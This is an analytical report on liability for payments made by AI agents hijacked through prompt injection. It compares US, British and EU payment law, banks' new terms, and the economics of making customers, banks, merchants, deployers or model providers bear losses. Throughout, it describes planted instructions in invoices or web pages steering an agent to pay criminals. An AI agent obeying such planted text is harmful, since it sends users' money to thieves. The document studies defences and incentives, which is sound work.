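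So a bank can't use its terms to make the homeowner bear the loss from an unauthorised transfer. If the transfer falls within the access-device exception, she bears the loss regardless of the terms.

A term might have some effect if the customer agreed that she authorises everything her agent does, instead of giving up a right. The bank would then argue that no unauthorised transfer had taken place. The Bureau accepts that a customer can give a third party actual authority, but not that an agreement can restrict her rights beyond what the law provides. A court would have to decide whether the term grants authority or restricts her rights. Blanket permission for payments that nobody foresaw, including ones a criminal chose, looks much more like a waiver.

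PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. The state had not reached a decision as of 8 December. Lawyers also expect court cases, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

### Credit cards

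Regulation Z, which covers American credit cards, also limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50 and makes the issuer prove authorisation. But the issuer can do this by showing "apparent" authority, whereas Regulation E's definition refers only to actual authority. Someone has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable to believe that person has permission.

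A hijacked agent can easily appear authorised. The homeowner signed up for it and linked her card, and the shop may have seen a valid signature from a registered agent. She would again argue that the criminal, not she, was using the card, and that she did nothing to make him look authorised. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the question open here too.

The benefit test can work against a cardholder. The association's paper cites a 2001 Connecticut appeal involving a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He couldn't claim unauthorised use because he had benefited, even though a third person may have run up the charges. A bank might argue that the homeowner benefits from her agent in general, but that would extend the case well beyond its facts, since she gained nothing from this payment.

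Credit card customers can also dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed, as Goodwin notes. This remedy doesn't depend on whether the agent had authority to pay. If the criminal charges $900 to the homeowner's card through a fake shop and nothing arrives, she can dispute the payment on that ground, and the issuer can pass the loss to the shop's acquirer. But if the hijacked agent buys a $900 laptop from an honest shop and has it sent to the criminal, the shop can show that it delivered the laptop as ordered, so the homeowner has to prove unauthorised use.

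The networks' zero-liability promises go further than the law, but they too cover only unauthorised payments. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for any action by an agent's provider and create no new dispute procedure. Those rules can't reduce the homeowner's rights under Regulation Z, but an issuer could cite them to refuse anything more.

### Business accounts

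An American business that lost $900 to the same fake invoice would have much less protection. Under Article 4A, a payment order binds the business if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The agent logged in with the business's credentials, so the procedure worked as intended. The business would also struggle to argue that the criminal got in from outside its systems, because he did so through its agent.

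The business could still argue that the procedure was unreasonable. A code sent to a phone is meant to show that a particular person approved the payment, but it is weak evidence of that once software reads the code and types it in. This argument would be stronger if the bank knew that the customer used an agent, and weaker if the bank had offered to restrict payments to approved payees and the business had refused, as Choice Escrow refused a second approver. In practice, a $900 claim is too small to be worth taking to an appeal court.

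Goodwin adds that Article 4A covers all wire transfers, including those sent by consumers. A consumer whose agent sends a wire may therefore have weaker rights than one whose agent makes an ordinary electronic transfer.

### What American banks and consumer groups want

Banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups attended the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium, but the white paper is the association's own summary. The association accepts that customers could lose a lot of money through their agents' mistakes, but concludes that immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry consider private rules binding everyone from developers to merchants. This approach would benefit banks because they could gain a claim against technology companies without owing customers anything more.

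Participants also suggested stronger measures, such as having states license AI providers and require them to post bonds to cover consumers' losses. Getting money-transmitter licences across the country, however, can cost $1 million and take two years. A standards body could also certify agents, and payment networks could refuse uncertified ones, much as they enforced chip-card standards. Some participants doubted that regulators could get companies to behave as well as possible by shifting liability. Companies did change their behaviour when they became liable for counterfeit cards and, in Britain, for scams, although that doesn't prove they reached the best level of care.

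The paper also warns that agents may choose cheaper payment methods, such as cryptocurrency systems, that lack the protections of cards. It is unclear how far Regulation E applies to those methods. An agent told to find the lowest price might give up its user's right to a refund to save a few cents.

Two consumer groups at the symposium, the Consumer Federation of America and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), want Congress to do more about payment fraud in general. Neither seems to have published a direct reply to the white paper. NCLC (2025) had already asked for gaps and ambiguities in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to be fixed. Rust (2026) told Congress on the federation's behalf, in *Statement for the Record*, that the Act's protection for people tricked into paying is "at best thin".

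Rust's other concern is enforcement. In May 2025 Congress overturned a rule that would have put large payment apps and digital wallets under federal supervision. Rust also reports that about half of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024 led to money or a correction, compared with 5% in November 2025 and under 1% by mid-December. The latest figures may be too low if companies were still handling recent complaints. Still, a legal right to a refund gives banks little reason to improve security if they expect no penalty for ignoring it.

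Chargeflow reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that worries about overregulation, urged the Bureau to update Regulation E so that customers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. As of November, the Bureau appeared to have issued no rule or guidance on agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year leaving agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to address them.

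### Britain: did the owner consent?

In Britain, regulation 67 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treats payment of the £900 invoice as authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must have given that consent in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank.

The bank would argue that the owner agreed to let the agent send instructions and that this instruction came through the agreed channel. The owner would argue that he consented to a series of payments to real suppliers, not to a criminal. The regulation supports both arguments because it makes the agreed procedure necessary for consent but doesn't make following the procedure proof of consent.

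If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund it unless the owner acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has the burden of proof, and a record that someone used valid credentials is not necessarily enough to meet it. An owner who gave the agent his banking password against the bank's terms would be in a weaker position than one who connected it through a licensed payment service. Consumers and microenterprises always have these protections, but a bank can contract out of some of them with a larger business.

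If the payment was authorised, the owner would seek a refund under the scheme for customers tricked into paying. But here the criminal deceived the agent, and the owner never saw the invoice. A bank could therefore argue that the ordinary refund rule doesn't apply because the payment was authorised, and that the scheme doesn't apply because nobody deceived the customer.

The owner can reasonably reply that the scheme covers small companies, and a company can be deceived only through whoever acts for it. If a fake invoice fools the bookkeeper, the company has a claim, so it could seem arbitrary to refuse one because software does the bookkeeping. In English criminal law, a person can already commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a computer system. But Parliament had to provide for that expressly in the Fraud Act 2006, and the refund scheme has no similar provision.

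An owner who never saw the payment could therefore have less protection than one who looked at it and approved it. If the agent had shown the owner the false bank details and he had pressed "approve", the criminal would have deceived him in the ordinary way, and the scheme would probably cover the loss. For American consumers, the reverse could be true, because approving the transfer makes it harder to claim that someone else initiated it.

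*Philipp v Barclays*, the 2023 Supreme Court decision on scams, may also help the owner a little, because it treated instructions from a customer's agent differently from the customer's own. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent's instruction is an attempt to defraud the customer, it must check with the customer before paying. But the judges had human agents in mind. A single £900 payment to a new account would also seldom give a bank such grounds, though a hundred similar payments from clients of the same software company might.

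### The Treasury's consultation

The British government has acknowledged that the rules may not fit agents. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, notes that the Payment Services Regulations predate modern AI. In Question 15, the Treasury asks how the regulations need to adapt, for example in their provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments.

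The Treasury wants Britain to lead the world in payments by agents, and the consultation says more about enabling them than about who should bear the losses when they go wrong. It asks about liability for unauthorised payments but doesn't mention the possible gap in the refund scheme.

Other parts of the consultation would affect agents. The government plans to let the Financial Conduct Authority replace the detailed law on customer authentication with more flexible rules. It also proposes giving licensed payment companies a new right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of varying payments. If an agent paid through such a mandate, the bank could have its own record of the limits the customer set, which would make disputes about consent easier to decide.

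The consultation closed on 6 October. Chargeflow found no published response from the Treasury by 16 November, so liability for agents' payments had not changed.

### The European Union

Britain based its regulations on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which contains the same test of consent. A customer can consent to a single payment or a series, and can do so through a licensed payment service. The directive doesn't address whether a general instruction to an AI agent covers a payment that a criminal inserted.

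Strong customer authentication can make it clearer who pays, because it ties the customer's approval to the amount and the recipient. This won't always favour the customer. If a customer confirms a €900 payment with a fingerprint after the bank's app has shown the criminal's account, the bank has good evidence of consent, even if the agent supplied that account.

If the user was absent, the bank may have relied on an earlier approval or an exemption. A customer whose bank did not require strong authentication bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently. This rule gives banks a reason to require strong authentication, but it helps the customer only if the payment was unauthorised.

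The new EU rules on refunds for tricked customers are unlikely to fill the gap, because they cover fraud by criminals who pose as the customer's bank, and the criminal in the invoice example posed as a supplier.

Article 26 of the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would set separate rules for agents that make contracts for consumers, according to Chargeflow. Consumers would choose whether the agent must ask before every purchase, some purchases or none. They would keep their consumer rights whichever they chose, and providers could face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The choice would leave a useful record of what the consumer allowed. But Article 26 doesn't cover financial services or specify who bears the loss from a stolen payment, and it would apply only a year after the Act took effect.

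### Who is likely to bear the loss first?

The table assumes that a criminal hijacked the agent with planted instructions, that the payment stayed within the user's limits, and that the user had not confirmed it.

| Payment | Jurisdiction | Likely first bearer of the loss | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer's bank transfer or debit card payment | United States | Customer | Whether the criminal "initiated" it, or the customer had given the agent an access device |
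| Credit card payment to a fake shop | United States | Issuer, then the shop or its acquirer | Whether the acquirer can recover from the shop |
| Credit card payment to an honest shop | United States | Customer | Whether a hijacked agent has apparent authority |
| Business bank transfer | United States | Business | Whether a security procedure designed for people is reasonable for agents |
| Consumer's or microenterprise's bank transfer | Britain | Customer | Whether consent covered the payment; if so, whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving the customer |
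| Larger business's bank transfer | Britain | Business | Whether consent covered the payment, and which protections the contract removed |
| Consumer's bank transfer | European Union | Customer | Whether a general instruction to an agent counts as consent |
| Cryptocurrency payment | United States | Customer | Whether Regulation E applies at all |

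## What if customers, banks or merchants bear the loss?

The law does not clearly settle who bears the loss when a hijacked agent makes a payment, so in autumn 2026 several large American banks told customers, through new terms or warnings, that the customer bears it. Some also stopped outside agents from moving money. Putting the whole loss on customers is one of three simple rules. The others put it on banks, as Britain does for many scams, or on merchants, as card networks did for counterfeit cards used at old terminals.

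### What American banks told their customers

In November, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement. Citi advises customers not to let these agents into their accounts. If a customer does so, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, including actions the customer did not intend and actions that go beyond what the customer allowed. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent followed the customer's instructions.

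The new section does not mention prompt injection, though "unintended actions" is broad enough to cover it. If login details leak after the customer gives them to an agent, Citi explicitly treats anything anyone does with them as authorised too. Unlike the sentence on agents' errors, the sentence on leaked details has no exception for applicable law.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says it "may" treat an AI tool's requests as the customer's own. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes firmer wording from the agreement itself, which treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank disclaims any monitoring of agents' actions, even when someone has manipulated an agent through prompt injection. Customers must cut off an agent's access themselves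 and keep proof that they did. These terms are all "subject to applicable law or regulation".

The bank already had a similar rule for people. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they had given access to, including transactions they "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this.

Other banks combined warnings with blocks. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the restrictions that three banks announced in October. The Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) and The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) cover the changes that followed.

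| Bank | What it did | On hacked agents | Legal exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | Barred outside agents from logging in or paying; made customers responsible for any they let in | Customer also answers for anyone using login details that leaked after the customer gave them to an agent | For agents' errors, but not in the sentence on leaked details |
| Wells Fargo | Made customers responsible; may block agents or require customers to register them | No monitoring, even after prompt injection | "Subject to applicable law or regulation" |
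| PNC | Disclaimed responsibility for agents from 18 November; restricted their payments | No wording reported | None reported |
| Citizens | Emailed customers that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does | No wording reported | None reported |
| JPMorgan | Blocked outside agents that use a customer's login; told customers they are responsible for agents | Warned of "rogue agents" | None reported |
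| Bank of America | Restricted agents' access to deposits; warned customers not to share passwords with AI assistants and that they are responsible for agents | No wording reported | None reported |

Citi has barred agents but has also written terms for customers who use them. Having both makes sense if some agents get past the bar, which is likely when banks struggle to tell an agent from its owner, because the terms then determine who pays. They cover only agents that use Citi's website or app, so they don't clearly apply when Muse buys something with a saved Citi card through the Link wallet.

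Regulators have reacted differently to the blocks, which can prevent theft, and the liability terms, which only determine who pays for it. In October, they privately welcomed the restrictions on access, according to Albu, though officials thought the law on authorisation and liability might need clarifying. By December, regulators were looking at whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026). California is examining major banks' terms over the same question.

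### The case for making customers pay

The user chooses the agent, decides which accounts it can reach and sets its limits, and nobody else can do these things as easily. In the tests on Google's payment protocol, a list of allowed payees stopped every payment that planted text had redirected to an attacker. A user who expects a full refund has less reason to keep such a list.

Suppose one bakery lets its agent pay only the 12 suppliers on file. Another lets its agent pay anyone up to £1,000, because the owner dislikes interruptions. If their bank refunds all losses from hijacked agents and recovers the cost through its fees, the first bakery helps cover the second one's losses. If customers are liable instead, the second bakery bears the risk it chose to take.

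Customer liability would also lead informed users to hand over fewer payments to agents, or only the safer ones. Users would gain nothing by falsely claiming that an agent acted on its own, since they would get no refund. The rule would be cheap to run because nobody would have to find out whether a criminal planted instructions or the agent made a mistake.

This argument is strong for precautions that users understand. Most users can decide whether an agent should be able to pay a stranger, but very few can judge how well its model resists hidden instructions, or whether the deployer keeps invoice text away from the part of the system that sends money.

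### Why a more secure agent may not sell

If users bear the losses, they should be willing to pay more for a safer agent, and deployers should want to build one. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained why this can fail. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer a price suited to a car of average quality. Some owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Buyers then offer even less, and more good cars leave the market.

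The earlier invoice example shows how this could happen with agents. Suppose the 10,000 invoices belong to 1,000 businesses, all of which keep lists of approved payees. Each business loses an average of £4.50 a year to hijacks if its deployer has no filter, and £1.80 if it has one. The filter costs the deployer £2 per business. Businesses that could see which agents had filters would pay up to £2.70 more for an agent with one, so the filter would be worth installing.

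Now suppose clients can't tell the agents apart, and half of the agents on sale have filters. A client buying at random can expect to save half of £2.70, so it will pay only £1.35 more than it would for an agent it knew had no filter. A deployer that spends £2 per client on a filter therefore loses 65p on each one. If deployers drop their filters until only one agent in ten has one, clients will pay only 27p extra.

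This problem is worse for agents than for used cars, because a deployer has to keep spending to keep its agent secure, while the owner of a good car already has it. The deployer can cut that spending without visibly changing the product. Even if most agents had filters and clients paid a fair price for the average agent, any one deployer could save £2 per client by dropping its filter.

Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A guarantee could work well here. If clients keep their lists, promising to refund every hijack would cost a deployer with a filter £3.80 per client (£1.80 for refunds and £2 for the filter), compared with £4.50 for a deployer without one. The safer company could therefore offer the guarantee at a lower price, and clients would not need to understand filters to choose that company. They would still have to believe that the deployer could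 and would pay, and the deployer would probably insist that they keep a list.

The protections that come with Muse and ChatGPT Wallet mostly cover ordinary shopping problems, so they reveal little about how well either agent resists hijacking. Published attack tests help, but they usually measure a model rather than the whole product, and a deployer can put a resistant model into a poorly secured product. A large company could learn more by paying specialists to test an agent before giving it access to the company's accounts. Smaller clients of the same product would benefit from any improvements the company demanded.

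### How customer liability weakens everyone else's care

A bank that does not pay for hijacks has less reason to look for them. Wells Fargo, for example, disclaims monitoring, although it may still screen agents' payments as part of its general fraud checks. British banks that could dismiss disputed cash machine withdrawals often failed to discover theft by their own staff.

Citi's rule on leaked login details could do more harm than its rule on agents' mistakes. Suppose a thief uses a leaked password to log in from a phone that the bank has never seen, and empties the account. The bank can detect the new phone and ask for a fingerprint or call the customer, so it can do far more to prevent this ordinary account theft than to prevent the hijacking of an agent. Yet under Citi's terms the customer would bear the loss, unless the law overrode those terms. The customer might also be unable to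 prove that the password had leaked from somewhere other than the agent, so having once used an agent could weaken a claim over any later theft.

The terms may affect customers even where courts would not enforce them. Someone who reads that the bank isn't responsible may not ask for a refund. Others may ask but hide that they used an agent, because admitting it would give the bank a reason to refuse. Banks would then get fewer and less accurate reports of hijacks, which would make it harder to spot a criminal attacking many customers in the same way.

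Lawsuits are unlikely to put much pressure on banks over small thefts. Wells Fargo's May agreement required arbitration for most disputes and had customers give up the right to join a class action. The bank listed no change to either term in its summary of the November update. A customer who lost $900 would therefore usually have to pursue the claim alone.

How customer liability affects people's use of agents depends on what they know about it. Cautious people may avoid agents that would have saved them time, while people who never read the terms will keep using agents as before. Demand seems strong among enthusiasts. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 37% of "AI power users" already use AI as their main tool for managing money. Consumers in the same company's research wanted an agent to ask before completing a purchase. Customer liability would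 probably encourage such confirmations, though they only help if the user checks what the agent is asking about.

### What would banks do if they had to pay?

There is a strong practical argument for making banks liable. The customer's bank is usually the last party that can stop the money before it leaves. It already handles disputes, can afford refunds and can spread losses across millions of customers. It can also compare payments across accounts. If 100 clients of one software company suddenly pay the same new account, their bank may notice even though each client sees only one odd payment.

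British banks improved their controls most where their liability for scams had risen most, so requiring banks to refund payments made by hijacked agents would probably also lead them to detect more fraud. A bank could hold an agent's first payment to a new payee and ask the owner about it. The bank would have to use a channel that the agent could not reach, because an agent that reads the owner's email might answer for the owner.

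A bank could also set conditions for letting an agent in, such as requiring the owner to approve a list of payees in the bank's own app or requiring the deployer to share what the owner had asked for. Wells Fargo has already reserved the right to require registration, according to Faisal. If a bank were liable, it would have a reason to use such powers to improve security, and deployers would have to cooperate to keep their access.

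However, the bank doesn't see the invoice or the user's instructions, and it can't retrain the model or redesign the agent. Blocking agents may be cheaper for it than learning to tell good payments from bad ones. Suppose the businesses in the invoice example all use one bank, which must refund the losses from every hijack. The businesses stop keeping lists and their deployer has no filter, so hijacks cost £9,000 a year. Agents save the businesses £2 of work per invoice, or £20,000 a year, and bring the bank £2,000 in extra income.

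About 500 of the 10,000 payments go to new payees, including all ten hijacked ones. If the bank holds each of these payments and contacts the owner, it spends £3 per payment and stops eight of the ten thefts.

| Bank's choice | Refunds | Cost of checks | Bank's extra income | Bank's gain or loss | Work saved for businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow agents without extra checks | £9,000 | £0 | £2,000 | −£7,000 | £20,000 |
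| Allow agents and check new payees | £1,800 | £1,500 | £2,000 | −£1,300 | £20,000 |
| Block agents | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The checks are worth having, since they cost £1,500 and prevent £7,200 of losses. But the bank does best by blocking agents, because it would bear all the losses and receive only a small part of the benefit. Blocking saves the bank £3,300 in refunds and checks, while its customers lose £20,000 of saved work.

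A fee of 13p for each payment by an agent would solve this. The bank would break even, and the businesses would willingly pay 13p to save £2. A bank can charge such a fee only if it can tell which payments come from agents, which is another reason for registration. Competition would also help, since businesses that value their agents could move to a bank that admits them, but customers have less choice when all the largest banks block agents at about the same time.

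Full refunds would also make users less careful. Under the British scheme, there was little sign that customers became careless once banks had to refund them, but that experience may understate the problem with agents. Agent owners are more tempted to be careless because removing limits and confirmations saves them time every day, while a scam victim gains nothing by being easier to fool.

Deployers would also have less to worry about, since clients who got their money back would have little reason to complain. Some users would falsely blame hijacks for purchases they regretted. A bank that can't see what the user told the agent would have trouble rejecting those claims, unless deployers gave it reliable records.

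### Are banks blocking agents because of fraud or to protect deposits?

The banks say they are protecting customers. Albu reports that Citi described its policy as a safeguard for accounts and information. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents until it works out who is liable for their payments. JPMorgan worries about thousands of rogue agents. These concerns are credible because attacks often succeed against the weaker models.

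Agents also threaten the cheap funding that banks get from checking accounts. The average American checking account pays 0.1%, but an agent could automatically move spare cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. A household that moved $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year on it instead of $10.

Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because people and businesses need some of that money for daily payments. But even a tenth of that cost would be $4.7 billion a year, while the best-documented theft through a hijacked agent involved about $200,000.

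The banks' actions fit both explanations. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab announced within one week that outside agents could not move customers' money. They still allow authorised services to read balances. Blocking transfers stops an agent from sending money to a criminal, but also from moving savings to a better account.

JPMorgan is also building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move spare money, and Schwab is introducing one called Charley. This could improve security, because a bank that supplies the agent can see both the customer's instructions and the payment, and would find it hard to deny responsibility for a hijack. Supplying the agent would also help the bank keep its customers' deposits.

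The new liability terms make the fraud explanation somewhat less convincing. If customers really bore every loss, a bank would have little financial reason to keep agents out, yet Citi disclaims the losses and bars the agents. Citi could still have at least two innocent reasons for doing both. It may doubt that its terms will hold up in court, and Lande warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' legal liability. Customers may also blame their bank for a theft it does not have to refund, and American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* points out this risk to the bank's reputation.

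A better test would be how banks treat different kinds of transfer. Payments to a long-standing supplier and transfers to the customer's existing savings account at another bank both carry little risk of theft. A bank concerned only about fraud could allow both fairly soon. If a bank allowed the supplier payments but kept blocking the savings transfers, the commercial explanation would look much stronger. By early December, no bank had publicly distinguished between the two.

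Banks probably block agents out of concern about both fraud and deposits. Both concerns are mostly about the future, since PYMNTS reports that Schwab was blocking Muse only dozens of times a week. Which one matters more still affects what a liability rule could achieve. Relieving banks of fraud losses should persuade them to allow agents if fraud is their main concern. If they are mainly concerned about deposits, customers would bear the losses and banks would still block the agents.

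### When the shop pays

A merchant can lose money when a customer's AI agent is hijacked elsewhere. Suppose a homeowner asks her agent to buy a printer. The agent reads a web page with hidden instructions that make it order a $900 laptop from an honest shop, for delivery to a criminal's address. The shop sees a registered agent with a valid signature and a working card, so it ships the laptop. The homeowner then tells her card issuer that she never authorised the purchase.

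If the issuer accepts her claim, it can usually pass the loss to the shop if the shop did not ask the issuer to confirm the buyer's identity. If an agent buys while its user is asleep, there may be nobody to respond to a request for a fingerprint. The issuer could then reverse the payment through a chargeback, and the shop would lose both the laptop and the $900.

Visa's October rules appear to reduce this risk, because they make cardholders responsible for what their agent's provider does. But a cardholder can still deny making the purchase, and the merchant may be unable to tell whether the agent was hijacked, the card was stolen or the cardholder is lying.

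There is sometimes a good case for making merchants pay. A shop controls its own website, so it can remove hidden instructions planted in a product review. It can also hold an expensive order going to a new address. If the shop is fake, its acquirer gave a criminal the means to take card payments and should have checked more carefully. In these cases, a chargeback puts the loss on someone who could have prevented it.

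The laptop seller had much less chance to do so. The chip rule worked fairly well because merchants could avoid liability for counterfeit cards by buying a terminal. Checking an agent's signature is also cheap, but a hijacked agent still has a valid one. A rule that made merchants pay unless they checked signatures would encourage them to check and keep out impostors, but it wouldn't stop this theft.

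Some merchants would respond by refusing orders from agents. Suppose the laptop cost the shop $720, and the shop makes $180 on a legitimate sale. It needs four legitimate sales to make up for one hijacked order. If agents bring in customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere, 100 legitimate orders earn the shop $18,000, enough to cover the losses from 25 hijacked ones. But if 90 of those 100 customers would have bought from the shop anyway, agents add only $1,800 in profit, and three hijacked orders are enough to make blocking agents worthwhile.

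A famous shop is therefore more likely to block agents than an unknown shop that needs agents to bring it customers. The Korea Daily reports that Amazon has blocked purchases through Muse and that United Airlines will limit ticket purchases by AI. Amazon's decision fits this pattern, but Amazon also earns money from adverts that an agent's user might never see, so fear of chargebacks may have had little to do with it.

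Other merchants would raise their prices. If 1 in 1,000 agent orders for the laptop were hijacked, the shop would lose an average of 72 cents per agent order. If agents placed a tenth of all orders and the shop charged everyone the same, it would need to add about 7 cents to the price of every laptop. People who shop for themselves would pay most of this cost, and agent users would bear so little of it that they would have no financial reason to choose a safer agent.

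Merchant liability would also make issuers less careful. An issuer that expects to reverse a suspicious payment has less reason to decline it, even though it can see the customer's past spending, which the shop can't. Dishonest customers would have a convincing new excuse to demand their money back, and small shops would often find it cheaper to give in than to contest the claim.

This rule matters little for bank transfers, which have no chargebacks. In the £900 invoice example, the real supplier received nothing, so the business still owes it the money. Making the supplier bear the loss might encourage it to protect its email, but would achieve nothing if the criminal had only copied its logo.

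### What pressure is left on deployers and model providers?

None of the three rules makes the deployer or the model provider pay for a hijack directly. Customer liability puts the least pressure on them, because each customer loses a small amount and has little power to negotiate. Banks and merchants can apply more pressure by blocking an agent, charging for access or demanding a contract that covers their losses.

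Bank of America is already writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS. The Korea Daily reports that PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants developers to bear responsibility for accidents. Being shut out of the largest banks seriously hurts a company selling a financial assistant. This gives deployers a reason to improve security if banks readmit agents that meet a clear standard, but not if banks exclude all agents regardless of quality.

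Companies that want to sell agents to large businesses evidently have reasons besides liability, including their reputation, to make those agents harder to hijack. Anthropic greatly reduced the success of prompt injection against its models during 2026 and published the results, even though no payment rule clearly made it liable for hijacks at the time. But other companies' models remained far easier to attack, so this pressure does not affect every company.

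It is also weakest against the kind of theft in the invoice example. A customer who loses £900 may blame the bank, the supplier or their own carelessness, and may never learn which model the agent used. One spectacular theft could damage a company more than thousands of small ones that nobody connects. Published figures on scams did not clearly lead British customers to leave the worst banks, even though those customers knew which bank they were using.

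A well-known company such as Meta or OpenAI has a valuable reputation to protect across many products. A small deployer may have no reputation to lose, and can close down and reopen under a new name. Clients looking for a cheap accounting agent are the most likely to encounter such deployers and the least likely to be able to test what they buy.

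## What if the deployer or the model provider bears the loss?

PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to pay when an agent's payment goes wrong. According to The Korea Daily, he said technology companies can't break things and fix them later when they're handling people's real money. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney similarly argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

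Banks would gain from such a rule because they would no longer be the obvious source of refunds. Neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have replied publicly to Demchak. Both ask the user to approve each purchase, which makes it easier to argue later that the purchase was the user's decision.

Meta and OpenAI each act as both model provider and deployer, so a rule making "AI companies" liable would apply to only one company for Muse or Dots. In the £900 invoice example, it could apply to two companies that control different defences, so it matters a good deal which of them pays.

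### What only the deployer can fix

The deployer decides which tools the agent has, which accounts it can reach and when it must stop and ask. A rule in the deployer's code that prevents invoices from changing a supplier's bank details would have prevented the £900 theft, but the model provider can't add that rule to someone else's product.

Users also hand over more decisions than they realise. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, said that consumers approve goals, not every click (Colliander, 2026, in *Bankerna*). The deployer's design determines which steps the agent takes to reach those goals.

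Some losses are beyond the customer's control. Wells Fargo's new terms require proof that the customer cut off an agent's access, and Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer has that proof and the agent carries on anyway. In that case, the customer can do nothing more to prevent the loss, but the deployer can fix the fault.

A deployer that had to cover losses from hijacked agents would also choose its model more carefully. Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks, and a deployer can test them once for all its clients.

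Liability could also improve the deployer's records, depending on who bears the burden of proof. If clients must prove that a hijack occurred, the deployer benefits from keeping sparse logs. But if the deployer must refund any disputed payment that it can't show the client wanted, it loses money when logs are missing.

### Careless users and false claims

If the deployer refunded every loss from a hijacked agent, users would again have less reason to keep lists of approved payees. But the deployer can build the list into the product, so that the agent refuses to pay anyone the user hasn't approved. A bank may not be able to do this.

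Making the deployer bear the loss doesn't completely solve the incentive problem, because its clients then have less reason to be careful. A client who expects a refund may approve every new payee without checking, and the deployer can see the approval but not whether the client phoned the supplier first. Clients may also connect the agent to more accounts than it needs, or switch off confirmations if the product lets them. The deployer then has to choose between annoying clients with restrictions and covering the losses their carelessness causes.

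Dishonest clients would be harder to deal with. If a client planted the hidden text himself and let the agent pay a friend, the deployer's log would show a real prompt injection. The friend's bank might be able to connect the two, but the deployer knows nothing about the receiving account, so it would need information from banks.

### Would agents only be allowed to buy small things?

A deployer that has to refund hijacked payments has a reason to keep payments small. Suppose it uses a filter, its clients keep no lists, and it earns 20p per payment after its other costs. Criminals hijack 4 payments in 10,000, so the expected refund on a £900 invoice is 36p and the deployer loses 16p on average. It breaks even on a £500 invoice, so it would rather refuse larger ones, even though the agent saves the client £2 of work on every invoice.

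Charging by value, as card networks already do, would solve this. A fee of 0.04% would cover the expected refund on a payment of any size, and most businesses would pay 36p to save £2.

Fees help less against the rare disaster in which one flaw affects thousands of clients on the same day. A cautious deployer might respond by limiting its agent to groceries and train tickets, or by asking for so many confirmations that clients do most of the work themselves. Some of this caution would be worthwhile, because agents shouldn't make certain payments unsupervised. Muse and Dots already ask about every purchase, although no clear rule makes their owners pay for hijacks.

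A small deployer may be less cautious because it is judgment-proof, meaning that it can lose only what it has. It can also charge less than a well-funded rival, since its price doesn't need to cover refunds it could never pay. Strict liability might therefore move clients towards the deployers least able to compensate them. Users install some agents, such as OpenClaw, themselves, so there may be no deployer to pursue.

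### One improvement, fifty products

A model provider can protect many products at once. Suppose 50 deployers like the one in the invoice example use the same model, and the provider can spend £40,000 a year on training that halves hijacks in every product. Filters still cost each deployer £2,000, and lists still cost each deployer's clients £500 in total.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Remaining loss | Total cost |
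|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and lists | £125,000 | £90,000 | £215,000 |
| Training and lists | £65,000 | £112,500 | £177,500 |
| Training, filters and lists | £165,000 | £45,000 | £210,000 |
| Training only | £40,000 | £225,000 | £265,000 |

Training and lists are the cheapest combination. Once training has halved the hijacks and clients keep lists, a filter saves each deployer only £1,350, which is less than the £2,000 it costs, so one improvement to the model makes 50 separate filters unnecessary.

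No single deployer would pay for the training, because it would save that deployer at most £4,500 a year. Deployers could share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay. A provider that bore the losses would do the training without being asked. The largest providers could also afford the refunds, which many deployers could not.

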